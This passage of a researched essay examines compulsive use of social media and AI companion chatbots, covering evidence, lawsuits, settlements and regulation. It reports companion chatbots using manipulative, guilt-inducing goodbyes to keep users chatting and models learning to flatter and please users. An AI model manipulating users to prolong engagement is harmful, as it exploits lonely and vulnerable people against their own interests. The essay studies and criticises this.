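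Competition may therefore remove the clumsy tactics and leave the most effective one. Harvard University's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in a chat if they suspect that a reply is meant to manipulate them. But De Freitas told Karpas that people are poor at detecting this tactic when it is used on them. People who read the exchange as outsiders did rate it as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they were no keener to quit.

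The audit hints that companies did not tune their chatbots' goodbyes for retention. Such tuning should have made the promise of one more thing common, but that promise made up only 16% of manipulative replies. The most common reply, a complaint about leaving so soon, was one of the two least effective. The models may instead have learned clingy farewells from fiction and role-play. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the cause is training, the developers' instructions or something else.

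Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave. But it is only one app, and it differs from the others in more than its purpose, so its record doesn't prove that its well-being mission made the difference.

### Relief from loneliness

Before De Freitas began studying goodbyes, Karpas recounts, his team had found that AI companions made people feel less lonely. In one of the team's experiments, published in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, a companion consistently reduced loneliness over a week. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the benefit.

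People also underestimated how much the companion would help them, whereas tempted people usually expect more from a temptation than they get. On this evidence, a lonely person who opens a companion app may be choosing sensibly, and might even open it too rarely.

The relief is real, but these experiments measured it over days at most. Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, calls AI companionship a "social snack" because it eases loneliness quickly but lacks what people need for lasting well-being (Stanford University, 2026). She and her colleague Zhao fear a cycle in which people with few friends use a companion heavily, see others less and become lonelier. Experiments lasting a week or less are too short to show whether that happens.

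### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, describes the longest randomized trial here. Over 28 days, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about eleven a day each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one. They also randomly assigned each participant to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked.

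The researchers detected no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. With roughly 330 people for each kind of voice, the trial could have missed small differences, but a warm voice evidently had no large effect on these outcomes in a month.

Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start. But every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot establish whether the chatbot caused the improvement or whether people who join such a study tend to feel better a month later anyway.

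The finding that attracted most attention is that participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were also more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so the link between use and outcomes is a correlation. If the chatbot had no effect but lonely people used it more, the heavy users would still have been lonelier at the end. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start helps only partly, because someone whose relationship breaks up in the second week may both chat more and feel worse.

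OpenAI reports in its summary of the trial that impersonal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The trial randomly assigned conversation topics but not the amount of use, so a comparison among heavy users loses much of the protection that random assignment gives. OpenAI describes the associations with longer daily use as not causal.

An average over ordinary volunteers may also hide effects on the people most at risk. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations alongside the trial and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Overuse was similarly uneven across participants in the Phone Dashboard trial.

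### Lonely users, or users made lonely

Outside such trials, researchers have to work with people who chose their own companions. For *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026), Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.ai and analysed the chat histories of 237 of them. These histories contained 4,664 sessions and about 465,000 messages, an average of about 100 messages per session.

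Participants chose one main reason for using character chatbots, such as productivity, entertainment or companionship. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to choose companionship, and those who chose it reported lower well-being (regression coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). The link between choosing companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who used the chatbots intensively or confided in them a lot.

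The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests a causal effect, though it qualifies this with "may". The survey compared different people at one time, so its results fit equally well with the reverse explanation, that unhappy people with few friends have more reason to confide in a chatbot at length. Zhang and Zhao describe a correlation, and according to Stanford University they are now trying to find out which features of the conversations might be driving it.

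*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that followed the same adults, from four English-speaking countries, for twelve months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use seemed to leave them lonelier later. If so, neither one-way explanation is right, and Zhang's circle becomes more plausible. Something else, such as a divorce or a move to a new city, could still cause both the chatbot use and the later loneliness.

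*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang et al., 2025) used social media data to approximate an experiment, comparing people who started using companions with similar people who did not. New users wrote more about their feelings and about other people, but also more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The study could match people only on what their posts revealed, so a private crisis might have led someone both to start using a companion and to write darker posts.

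The table ranks the evidence by how well it can show cause, from random assignment, the strongest, to people's own accounts, such as the 334 Reddit posts about chatbot addiction that the UBC release is based on.

| Evidence | Basis of the comparison | What it can show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chai's live tests | Chance, among real users | Picking replies for engagement makes people talk longer and come back more |
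| Farewell experiments | Chance, among paid volunteers | A manipulative reply delays leaving by up to 82 seconds on average |
| Loneliness experiments | Chance, for the short comparison | A companion relieves loneliness soon afterwards |
| Four-week ChatGPT trial | Chance, for voice and topic only | Neither had a large effect; the effect of using a chatbot at all remains unknown |
| Twelve-month study | The same people over time | Which change tended to come first |
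| Yuan and colleagues | Similar people who did and did not start | Whether new users changed differently, if the matching is good |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | Different people at one time | Who is worse off, but not why |
| Reddit posts | None | That some people believe a chatbot has harmed them |

The evidence is weakest for the outcomes people care about most. Randomized experiments have measured how companions affect conversation length, but in the year-long studies of loneliness, people chose for themselves how much to use them. Chai's tests lasted a month and enrolled thousands of people, so a company could run a good long-term trial of well-being by adding little more than a few survey questions.

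### The dispute over "addiction"

In a study presented at a 2026 conference on human–computer interaction, Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and colleagues examined 334 posts by people who called themselves addicted to AI chatbots or worried that they might be. They compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict with the rest of life and relapse after quitting. They found three main patterns. Some users were absorbed in role play and fantasy worlds, some had become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and others could not stop asking chatbots for information.

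Many said they thought about the chatbot constantly, felt anxious when they tried to quit, or saw their work and relationships suffer. One wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." Deleting an app is a commitment device, and this user kept reversing it. For a single sentence, that is clear evidence of compulsion as defined here.

Yoon complains that some researchers deny AI addiction is a real issue, but they have reasons. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argued in *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (2025) that questionnaires on "ChatGPT addiction" borrow their criteria from substance use and may label ordinary heavy use as illness. Criteria such as thinking about something all day and feeling better on returning to it would also fit a person who is writing a novel or has just fallen in love.

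Chatbot addiction is not a clinical diagnosis. The nearest comparison is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization recognizes. To be diagnosed, a person must have impaired control over gaming, increasingly put it ahead of other activities, and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year and with serious damage to their life. Someone can describe all of these in a Reddit post about a chatbot, but nobody has examined that person, who might have depression or an anxiety disorder that better explains the chatting.

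The sample also limits what the posts can establish. The researchers selected people who already suspected they were addicted, so their descriptions would be expected to resemble addiction, and 334 posts can't show how common the problem is. The study does make a strong case that some users feel unable to stop, which matters whether or not doctors ever call it addiction. UBC's release goes further, calling the study the first to make a strong case for AI addiction.

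The disagreement is partly about blame, since "addiction" can suggest that the product is at fault, as with cigarettes, or that the user is ill. The UBC researchers blame design as well as loneliness, citing instant replies, constant agreement and Character.ai's deletion message. Attached users said that building relationships with real people helped them most, which fits both causes. A woman who spends two hours a night with a companion because she has nobody to ring has a different problem from one who ignores her friends' calls to keep chatting.

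The researchers also disagree about remedies. Shen says some users don't know that chatbots are not real, and her team proposes reminders within the chat that the bot is not human, which legislators also favour. Michal Luria, who studies chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that very few users are confused about this, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. If Luria is right, a reminder is a soft commitment that addresses the wrong weakness. The participants who said a polite goodbye to Jessie already knew she was a chatbot.

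### Users who would choose it again

Some people use companions heavily and don't want to stop. UBC quotes one user who has no romantic options in real life and uses a chatbot to create stories and daydream. According to Harvard University, an earlier study by De Freitas found that about half of Replika users had a romantic relationship with their companion. Frankfurt would ask whether these users want to be moved by that attachment. If they do, their use is not compulsive, even if it looks strange to others.

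Some evidence suggests that users see benefits that last beyond the conversation itself. In interviews by Yuan and colleagues, people said that companions gave them emotional support and a place to rehearse social situations, although some also described relying on them too much and withdrawing from others. A shy man who practises a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with his brother has used the chatbot much like a coach.

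Such endorsement deserves weight, but a companion can influence it unusually strongly. It can tell a user every night how much the relationship means, and a model that has learned to please will seldom suggest that she use it less. As with a persuasive coach, her opinion after a few weeks away would be better evidence, provided it didn't just reflect that she missed the companion.

A company can drop the manipulative goodbyes and still respect these users. In the experiment that measured enjoyment most directly, people expected to enjoy staying just as much after a plain farewell as after a promise of one more thing. So a user who values her companion would lose little enjoyment if it answered "I'm going to bed" with "Good night".

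## Laws, court cases and company policies

When the woman puts her phone down at half past midnight, the video company has made money from her staying up late, and she is left tired. Courts and governments have begun trying to change that by making companies pay for harm, restricting particular features, or requiring reminders and time limits. Most of these measures are very new, and the strictest protect only people under 18, so for now she depends on her own blocker and on whatever the company promises.

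### The first verdict on addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing their products to be addictive. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known in court as K.G.M., said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report that jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours before finding Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question, according to Good Morning America, and the jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages.

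Such cases are hard to bring because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore focused on features that work the same way whatever a video is about, such as autoplay and infinite scroll (a feed that never ends). After the verdict, Meta and Google argued that Section 230 protected them anyway and asked for a new trial. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June. According to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*, she held that the law does not address companies' design choices and pointed out that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content.

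I doubt that design and content separate so neatly. Autoplay would keep few people awake if the next video were always dull. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the chance that an item hooks a user can depend on the item as well as on how quickly the app plays it. A jury can ignore content when it assigns blame, but design and content still cause the harm together. Meta says the plaintiffs are trying to get around both Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July and that Google said it would appeal too. An appeals court could still reject Kuhl's reading.

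Jurors also had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one particular person. Meta says nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. Research on average effects doesn't resolve this because it doesn't identify which people were harmed. For example, the small average improvement in mood among adults who left Facebook could hide serious harm to a few people. A jury therefore has to work from one person's history.

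No second case in the Los Angeles series has reached a verdict. A trial planned for August was called off when Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled and the plaintiff dropped the claims against Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026). The next case, brought by two teenagers, reached jury selection. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), Meta settled with the second of them on 30 October, and Snap settled with both the following Monday.

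Morris, in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that about 9,800 injury cases were still pending, some 2,000 of them from school districts. If each of the other 7,800 settled for $2 million, the companies would owe $15.6 billion. Many would probably settle for less, since the two teenagers' cases were days away from a jury. But even a much smaller total would give the companies a reason to look for their most harmful features.

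Liability is attractive mainly because a regulator doesn't have to know which feature keeps people up at night. The company has the data and can find out for itself. The drawback is that engineers can't learn what to remove from a $6 million award, and they learn even less from a confidential settlement. A company could also respond by adding warnings that help it in court but do little for users. There is no evidence yet that the verdict has changed how long people spend on these platforms or how they feel.

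### Can attachment be a defect?

Lawyers have made a similar argument about companion chatbots. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had become intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product so far as the claims concerned alleged defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

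In January 2026, before a jury heard the case, the companies agreed to settle it and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms, according to Citizen Digital's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case. The settlements therefore don't establish that the chatbot caused a death, or that a company is liable when a user comes to depend on its product.

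The argument for treating dependence as a defect starts from ordinary product law. A manufacturer may be liable if it could have foreseen the harm and had a reasonable, safer design available. Chatbots plausibly meet both conditions. Chai Research measured how much longer people talked when it selected replies for engagement, so a company can foresee at least that effect. Flourish let users leave without pressure, so a safer way to handle goodbyes is available. The company is also better placed than the user to prevent the harm, because she cannot inspect how it trained the model and, if she is naive, won't foresee her own reaction to it.

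The comparison with other defective products is imperfect, however, because many people open a companion app hoping to become attached, whereas nobody wants a car's brakes to fail. Sofi (2026) writes in *What China's Emotional AI Rules Get Right About Chatbot Design* that the product is working as intended when a lonely teenager bonds with a character that remembers personal details. A product that works as intended can still be defective, but the court would have to decide how much attachment is too much.

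Chatbots also make Kuhl's distinction between content and features harder to apply. On Instagram, other users supply the content and Meta supplies the autoplay. When a companion chatbot answers a goodbye with "I need you", the company's own model generates the words. Section 230 was meant to cover other people's posts, so it seems a weaker defence here. But the words are also the feature the plaintiff objects to, so a jury could not ignore the content, and an order to remove them would look more like a restriction on speech than an order to remove autoplay would.

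Plaintiffs have begun to use the theory against general-purpose chatbots. Several state attorneys general have sued OpenAI over the risks of ChatGPT's design for children, and a child's parents have sued Google over its Gemini chatbot in Google Classroom, according to UA.News' *Snap settles lawsuit over alleged harm to teenagers’ mental health*. These are allegations, and both chatbots have many uses besides companionship, which will make it harder to show that they are designed to create attachment.

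### Meta's two-hour limit

The most detailed rules so far came from the settlement of a lawsuit against Meta. A group of American states sued the company in 2023, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without accepting the allegations. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day. It sets limits for users under 18 in the participating states, which only a parent can lift. Some of these limits tighten if competitors adopt similar terms.

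| | Initial terms | If rivals agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Meta's payment over ten years | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes an agreement under which Meta pays the larger of two sums only if YouTube and TikTok also pay. The states put the maximum payment at $17 billion. Meta must also prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use, let them turn off autoplay, and offer them an unpersonalized feed.

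Suppose the woman were seventeen, watching short clips on Instagram, and had used half an hour by 10:40. Under the initial terms, she would see five prompts before the app closed at midnight, half an hour before she would otherwise have stopped. The two-hour limit would not take effect until 12:10. These terms would shorten her worst night but not get her to bed by eleven. Under the stricter terms, the night block would close the app at ten.

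Meta's two-hour daily limit will probably affect only heavy users, since it allows about as much time on two platforms as the average user spends on all platforms. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to impose 2-hour daily limit, block teen Instagram, Facebook night use* (2026), it also excludes messages and long videos. Even the stricter version might change little for a teenager who spends an hour a day on each app.

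It is also odd that autoplay and infinite scroll, the features at the centre of K.G.M.'s case, can both stay. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or her parent switches it off, and a teenager who would switch it off at breakfast may never think of it while the videos are playing.

These limits are not commitment devices in the sense used here, because the teenager doesn't choose them. They are more like the wax that, as Elster notes, Ulysses put in his rowers' ears. That doesn't make them wrong, since parents restrict children in many ways, and a parent who controls the limit can make an exception, which a timer can't. But the best evidence for limits comes from adults who chose their own, and a teenager who resents a limit has more reason to look for a way around it.

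She could open TikTok instead. Meta says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the research partly supports it. Participants in the Phone Dashboard trial who spent less time on limited apps spent more than half of the saved time on other apps on their phones.

This explains why the agreement mentions rivals. A company that is the only one to limit use may lose users to its competitors, much as a student who is the only one to quit Instagram loses touch with her friends. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) presents the conditional payment as a cushion against that loss. But the terms give YouTube and TikTok little reason to join voluntarily, since each would have to pay as much as the $5.3 billion that Meta is holding back. They are more likely to agree if they expect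 to lose lawsuits against them.

The payments alone are unlikely to change how Meta makes money. They come to at most $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of the company's roughly $200 billion revenue in 2025. Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the sums "peanuts". The required changes to the apps, and an independent auditor who can report to the states, matter more.

Nobody knows yet whether those changes help. Meta has four months from late August 2026 to offer the unpersonalized feed, six months to introduce the night block and a year to deploy accurate age checks. Its list of protections therefore describes what it must do, and some of the most important requirements aren't due until 2027. The daily limits and pauses last five years, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta*, so researchers will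 have time to study them if Meta shares the data.

### What age checks cost everyone else

A platform can apply rules for teenagers only if it knows which users are teenagers. Meta's age checks must not mistake more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds, or more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds, for adults. If Meta hasn't verified the age on a new account after 14 days, it must treat the user as a teenager.

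Those targets concern children whom the software mistakes for adults. Far more people are affected when it mistakes adults for children. If it misjudged 2% of 200 million adults as teenagers, four million people would have to prove their age or accept a teenager's limits. Proof might mean a face scan or an identity document, and many adults would rather not give either to a company that already knows a great deal about them. Some might also have good reason to stay anonymous, for instance if they use the platform to discuss an illness.

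Meta wants app stores to verify users' ages and pass the result to every app. That would reduce the number of companies that handle the documents people use to prove their age. It would also move the work, and some of the blame for mistakes, from Meta to the companies that run the stores.

### Rules about features

A government can restrict a feature without a jury verdict. In February 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against large platforms, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke that law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations, and said TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss. TikTok can contest the finding before any final decision.

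New York's SAFE for Kids Act, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from showing algorithmically curated feeds to users under 18 without a parent's consent. Platforms must comply starting 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. Allcott and colleagues see an advantage in such laws because they leave access open while addressing the way a platform may worsen self-control problems.

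Some evidence supports both approaches, but it comes only from adults. Twitter users spent less time on the site when their feed was chronological, and they liked the tweets almost as much. SwitchTube's search-first version gave people a greater sense of control but increased their viewing time, so a regulator who judged it by screen time would consider it a failure.

Free expression is the most serious legal objection in the United States. Platforms argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech, as it is for a newspaper editor. Sofi points to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required platforms to assess and restrict content for children. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that parts of it probably violated the First Amendment. A rule that turns off autoplay for all videos seems easier to defend than one that requires companies to judge which videos are harmful.

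### Europe's proposal on emotional dependence

On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would extend rules on product features to chatbots. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains the proposal's Article 14, which covers both AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would have to assess this risk before launch, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring it afterwards. Social networks and games would not be allowed to activate a chatbot automatically for minors or encourage them to use it.

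Roeingh's main worry is that individually innocent messages can add up to harm. A companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed her, and invites her to come back whenever she feels misunderstood. A friend might say all of this, but after months of it the child may rely on the companion instead of on people. The same companion may also affect a ten-year-old very differently from a seventeen-year-old.

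This makes the required risk assessment difficult. A company can check in an afternoon whether its chatbot pleads with users who say goodbye, but a test that short can't show whether a child will depend on the chatbot months later. The four-week ChatGPT trial detected no effect of a more engaging voice on dependence. A company could get a similar result from a short test on its own users and present it as proof of safety.

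Roeingh also notes that Article 14 doesn't expressly address how a company trains its model. A chatbot can learn from users' ratings to be agreeable, without anyone designing a feature to create attachment. The provider would still be responsible for how the chatbot behaves, but might find the cause hard to remove.

The proposal would also bar chatbots, by default, from using what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. This would remove much of what makes a companion chatbot seem to know its user. The exception matters because a chatbot needs to take into account suicidal thoughts that a child mentioned the night before.

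But the exception might not cover self-control. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks a chatbot at breakfast to refuse to talk to her after eleven at night. If the chatbot cannot keep that request until the evening, it cannot enforce it. A rule meant to prevent dependence would then also remove a commitment device. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting minors save specific instructions, such as a bedtime, without saving everything else they say.

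### Reminders to take a break

Lawmakers have found it easier to draft rules that interrupt use. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for services that simulate a personality and engage users emotionally. According to Sofi, the draft required a pop-up suggesting a break after two hours of continuous use, and required a human to step in when a user mentioned suicide. The draft shows only what the regulator was considering; companies must follow the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026.

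California's SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind her at least every three hours that she should take a break and that she isn't talking to a person.

A timer is simple to build, and it raises fewer questions about privacy and speech because it doesn't analyze what people say. It is also a weak measure, because people can dismiss the reminder or stop before it appears. If the woman spent 10:40 until half past midnight with a companion instead of a video feed, she would see neither a two-hour nor a three-hour reminder, since only an hour and fifty minutes would have passed.

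The studies of phone interruptions give little reason to expect more, since even well-timed pop-ups did not clearly reduce people's total use. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human repeat what most users already know.

The Chinese draft also barred companies from training models on logs of emotional conversations unless the user gave separate consent. Chai's method depended on such logs, so a rule like this could deprive a similar system of its best data, and officials would not have to decide whether a particular reply was manipulative. The consent exception weakens the rule, because a user who is attached to her AI companion may agree to almost anything its makers ask for.

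Sofi suggests that American regulators could borrow some of these mechanisms, but not the whole scheme, which ties content to "socialist core values". He would impose duties like those of a doctor or financial adviser on companies that collect personal information through long relationships with users. These companies could not use what a user confides to keep her there longer against her own interests. I think this is the most promising idea for adults, since it leaves them free to have a companion and restricts only what the company may do with their trust. A court would still have to decide what a particular user's interests were.

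### Limits that users can change

Allcott and colleagues propose measures that leave the decision to the user. Governments could require platforms and phone makers to offer better tools for setting limits and to regularly prompt people to consider using them. A stronger version would give everyone a default limit, which they could change or switch off.

The case for this is that more people set limits when prompted. Most large platforms and phones already have tools for setting limits, but few people use them, partly because companies put them deep in settings menus. In the Phone Dashboard trial, which guided people through setting limits, most participants set them. Even people who are unsure whether they need a limit will consider one if their phone prompts them.

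That trial didn't test default limits. Its participants set their own limits after thinking about how much they wanted to use each app. Someone who finds a two-hour limit already on her phone hasn't made that plan and may turn the limit off the first time it annoys her. A naive user is especially likely to, because she expects to manage without it. The company that builds the tool may also prefer a limit that people can dismiss with a tap. A law would therefore have to require a limit and also specify the delay before a change to it takes effect.

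The objection from paternalism is weak here because people who are content with their phone use could switch a default off once. A ban on the feature would not give them that choice.

Allcott and colleagues are less confident about such tools for teenagers, who may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them. Parents can act for them, but withholding a smartphone risks leaving a child out. Wait Until 8th, an American pledge to delay smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, reduces this risk. A family's pledge takes effect only when at least ten families from the same grade and school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone. More than 145,000 families have joined. Because the pledge binds parents as well as their children, it is one of the few working examples of a shared commitment.

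School phone rules also restrict everyone at once. By May 2026, at least 37 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted them, and Allcott and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that find better well-being or academic performance. These rules apply only during the school day, while Australia bars children under 16 from the major platforms altogether. Allcott and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether not using the platforms is better than using them without regulation, since some young people find friends online whom they couldn't find nearby.

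### What companies promise and how they earn

Adults who use chatbots depend mostly on company policy for protection. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it did not aim to hold people's attention and cared more about whether they did what they came to do. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In the same statement, OpenAI said that it looked at whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. People may well return because it is useful, but they may also return out of habit, and return visits are a standard measure of engagement.

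In its January 2026 principles for Claude, Anthropic says the chatbot should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about someone is, so that people come back for real value and not out of compulsion. The company requires users to be adults. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. According to Sofi, it left engagement optimization unchanged for adults, who can be just as vulnerable.

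These are all statements about aims, which are hard to check from outside. The Harvard team's audit of goodbyes shows how someone could check part of such a statement, but it didn't include ChatGPT or Claude. OpenAI's account of the flattering update to GPT-4o shows that a company can miss its aim without abandoning it.

Character.AI's rule is easier to verify, since a researcher could try to open an account as a fifteen-year-old. It is harder to find out where the teenagers went. Any who moved to PolyBuzz joined an app that used manipulative goodbyes more than twice as often as Character.AI in the Harvard audit. Others lost a companion that comforted them, and some may have turned to a friend or a parent. Without data on what they did next, it is unclear whether the ban helped or harmed them on average.

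The way a company earns money affects how easily it can keep its promises. According to MLex, K.G.M.'s case challenged an "attention economy" in which platforms earn advertising revenue by maximizing the time people spend. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use. If that is right and every minute earns the same, a platform that completely solved those problems would lose 31% of its advertising income from the users the estimate covers. Few companies would accept that unless a court or a law required it.

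A subscription works differently. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for a chatbot and each message costs the company two cents to answer. The company keeps $14 if she sends 300 messages and $2 if she sends 900. As long as she renews, it gains nothing from keeping her up late. Renewal also gives her planning self a regular chance to decide, in the daytime, whether the service is worth the money, though automatic renewal removes most of that chance.

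A company that sells subscriptions profits from dependence if dependence is why people renew. One that sells extra messages or a more affectionate character in a companion app profits directly from users' attachment. A company that offers a free service has a reason to build a habit first and start charging later.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising on ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans, and repeated its promise not to optimize for time spent. The following month, Anthropic said it would keep advertisements out of Claude because they would create an incentive to increase engagement. That argument is reasonable, and it also suits a company that earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers. Because every extra conversation can now bring in advertising money, OpenAI's promise costs more to keep than it did, though this doesn't make the promise false.

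### "Addictive" or only "engaging"

Each of these measures depends on distinguishing features that exploit people from features they simply like. Kleinberg and colleagues showed with a model that screen time does not distinguish the two, so evidence that a company kept a feature because it lengthened sessions is also ambiguous.

Allcott and colleagues suggest asking whether users would want a feature if they were choosing in advance. Under this test, the feature is addictive if users would rather not have it but use it once it is in front of them, and engaging if they would choose to have it tomorrow as well as now.

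A court or regulator could turn this into an experiment. The platform would ask one random group of users each morning whether they wanted autoplay that evening, and apply their answers. It would ask another group in the evening, while they were watching. If 70% of the first group declined autoplay and only 20% of the second did, many people would be using a feature they had not wanted. If 20% declined in both groups, most users would like it. Platforms run experiments of this size all the time, but outsiders can't run one without a platform's cooperation, which is one reason Allcott and colleagues want researchers to have access to platform data.

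The test works best when applied to one feature at a time. Someone might choose in advance to keep a companion that remembers her interviews, and also choose one that lets her go to bed. A regulator who asked only whether she wants the companion would miss these separate preferences. To detect the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues found, the regulator would also have to ask what she would choose for her whole group of friends.

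Another difficulty is that naive users see no reason to switch autoplay off in advance. Showing them last month's record before they choose might help. Users also disagree about features, and economists can't say what share of them must reject a feature before a court should call it defective. Where opinion is divided, requiring a real choice with a sensible default seems better than a ban.

Failing the test wouldn't prove negligence either. By Allcott and colleagues' estimate, overuse costs the average person about 22 cents a day, and few courts would award compensation for a loss that small. The jury in K.G.M.'s case had to consider whether the companies had been careless and had contributed to serious harm, not whether she would have chosen autoplay in advance.

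She was also only nine when she started. The test assumes she has considered values about how to spend her time, but at that age she had hardly begun to form them. Her parents can say what they want for her, but asking her again at twenty would come closer to her own view. By then, though, eleven years of using the feed may have influenced her answer.
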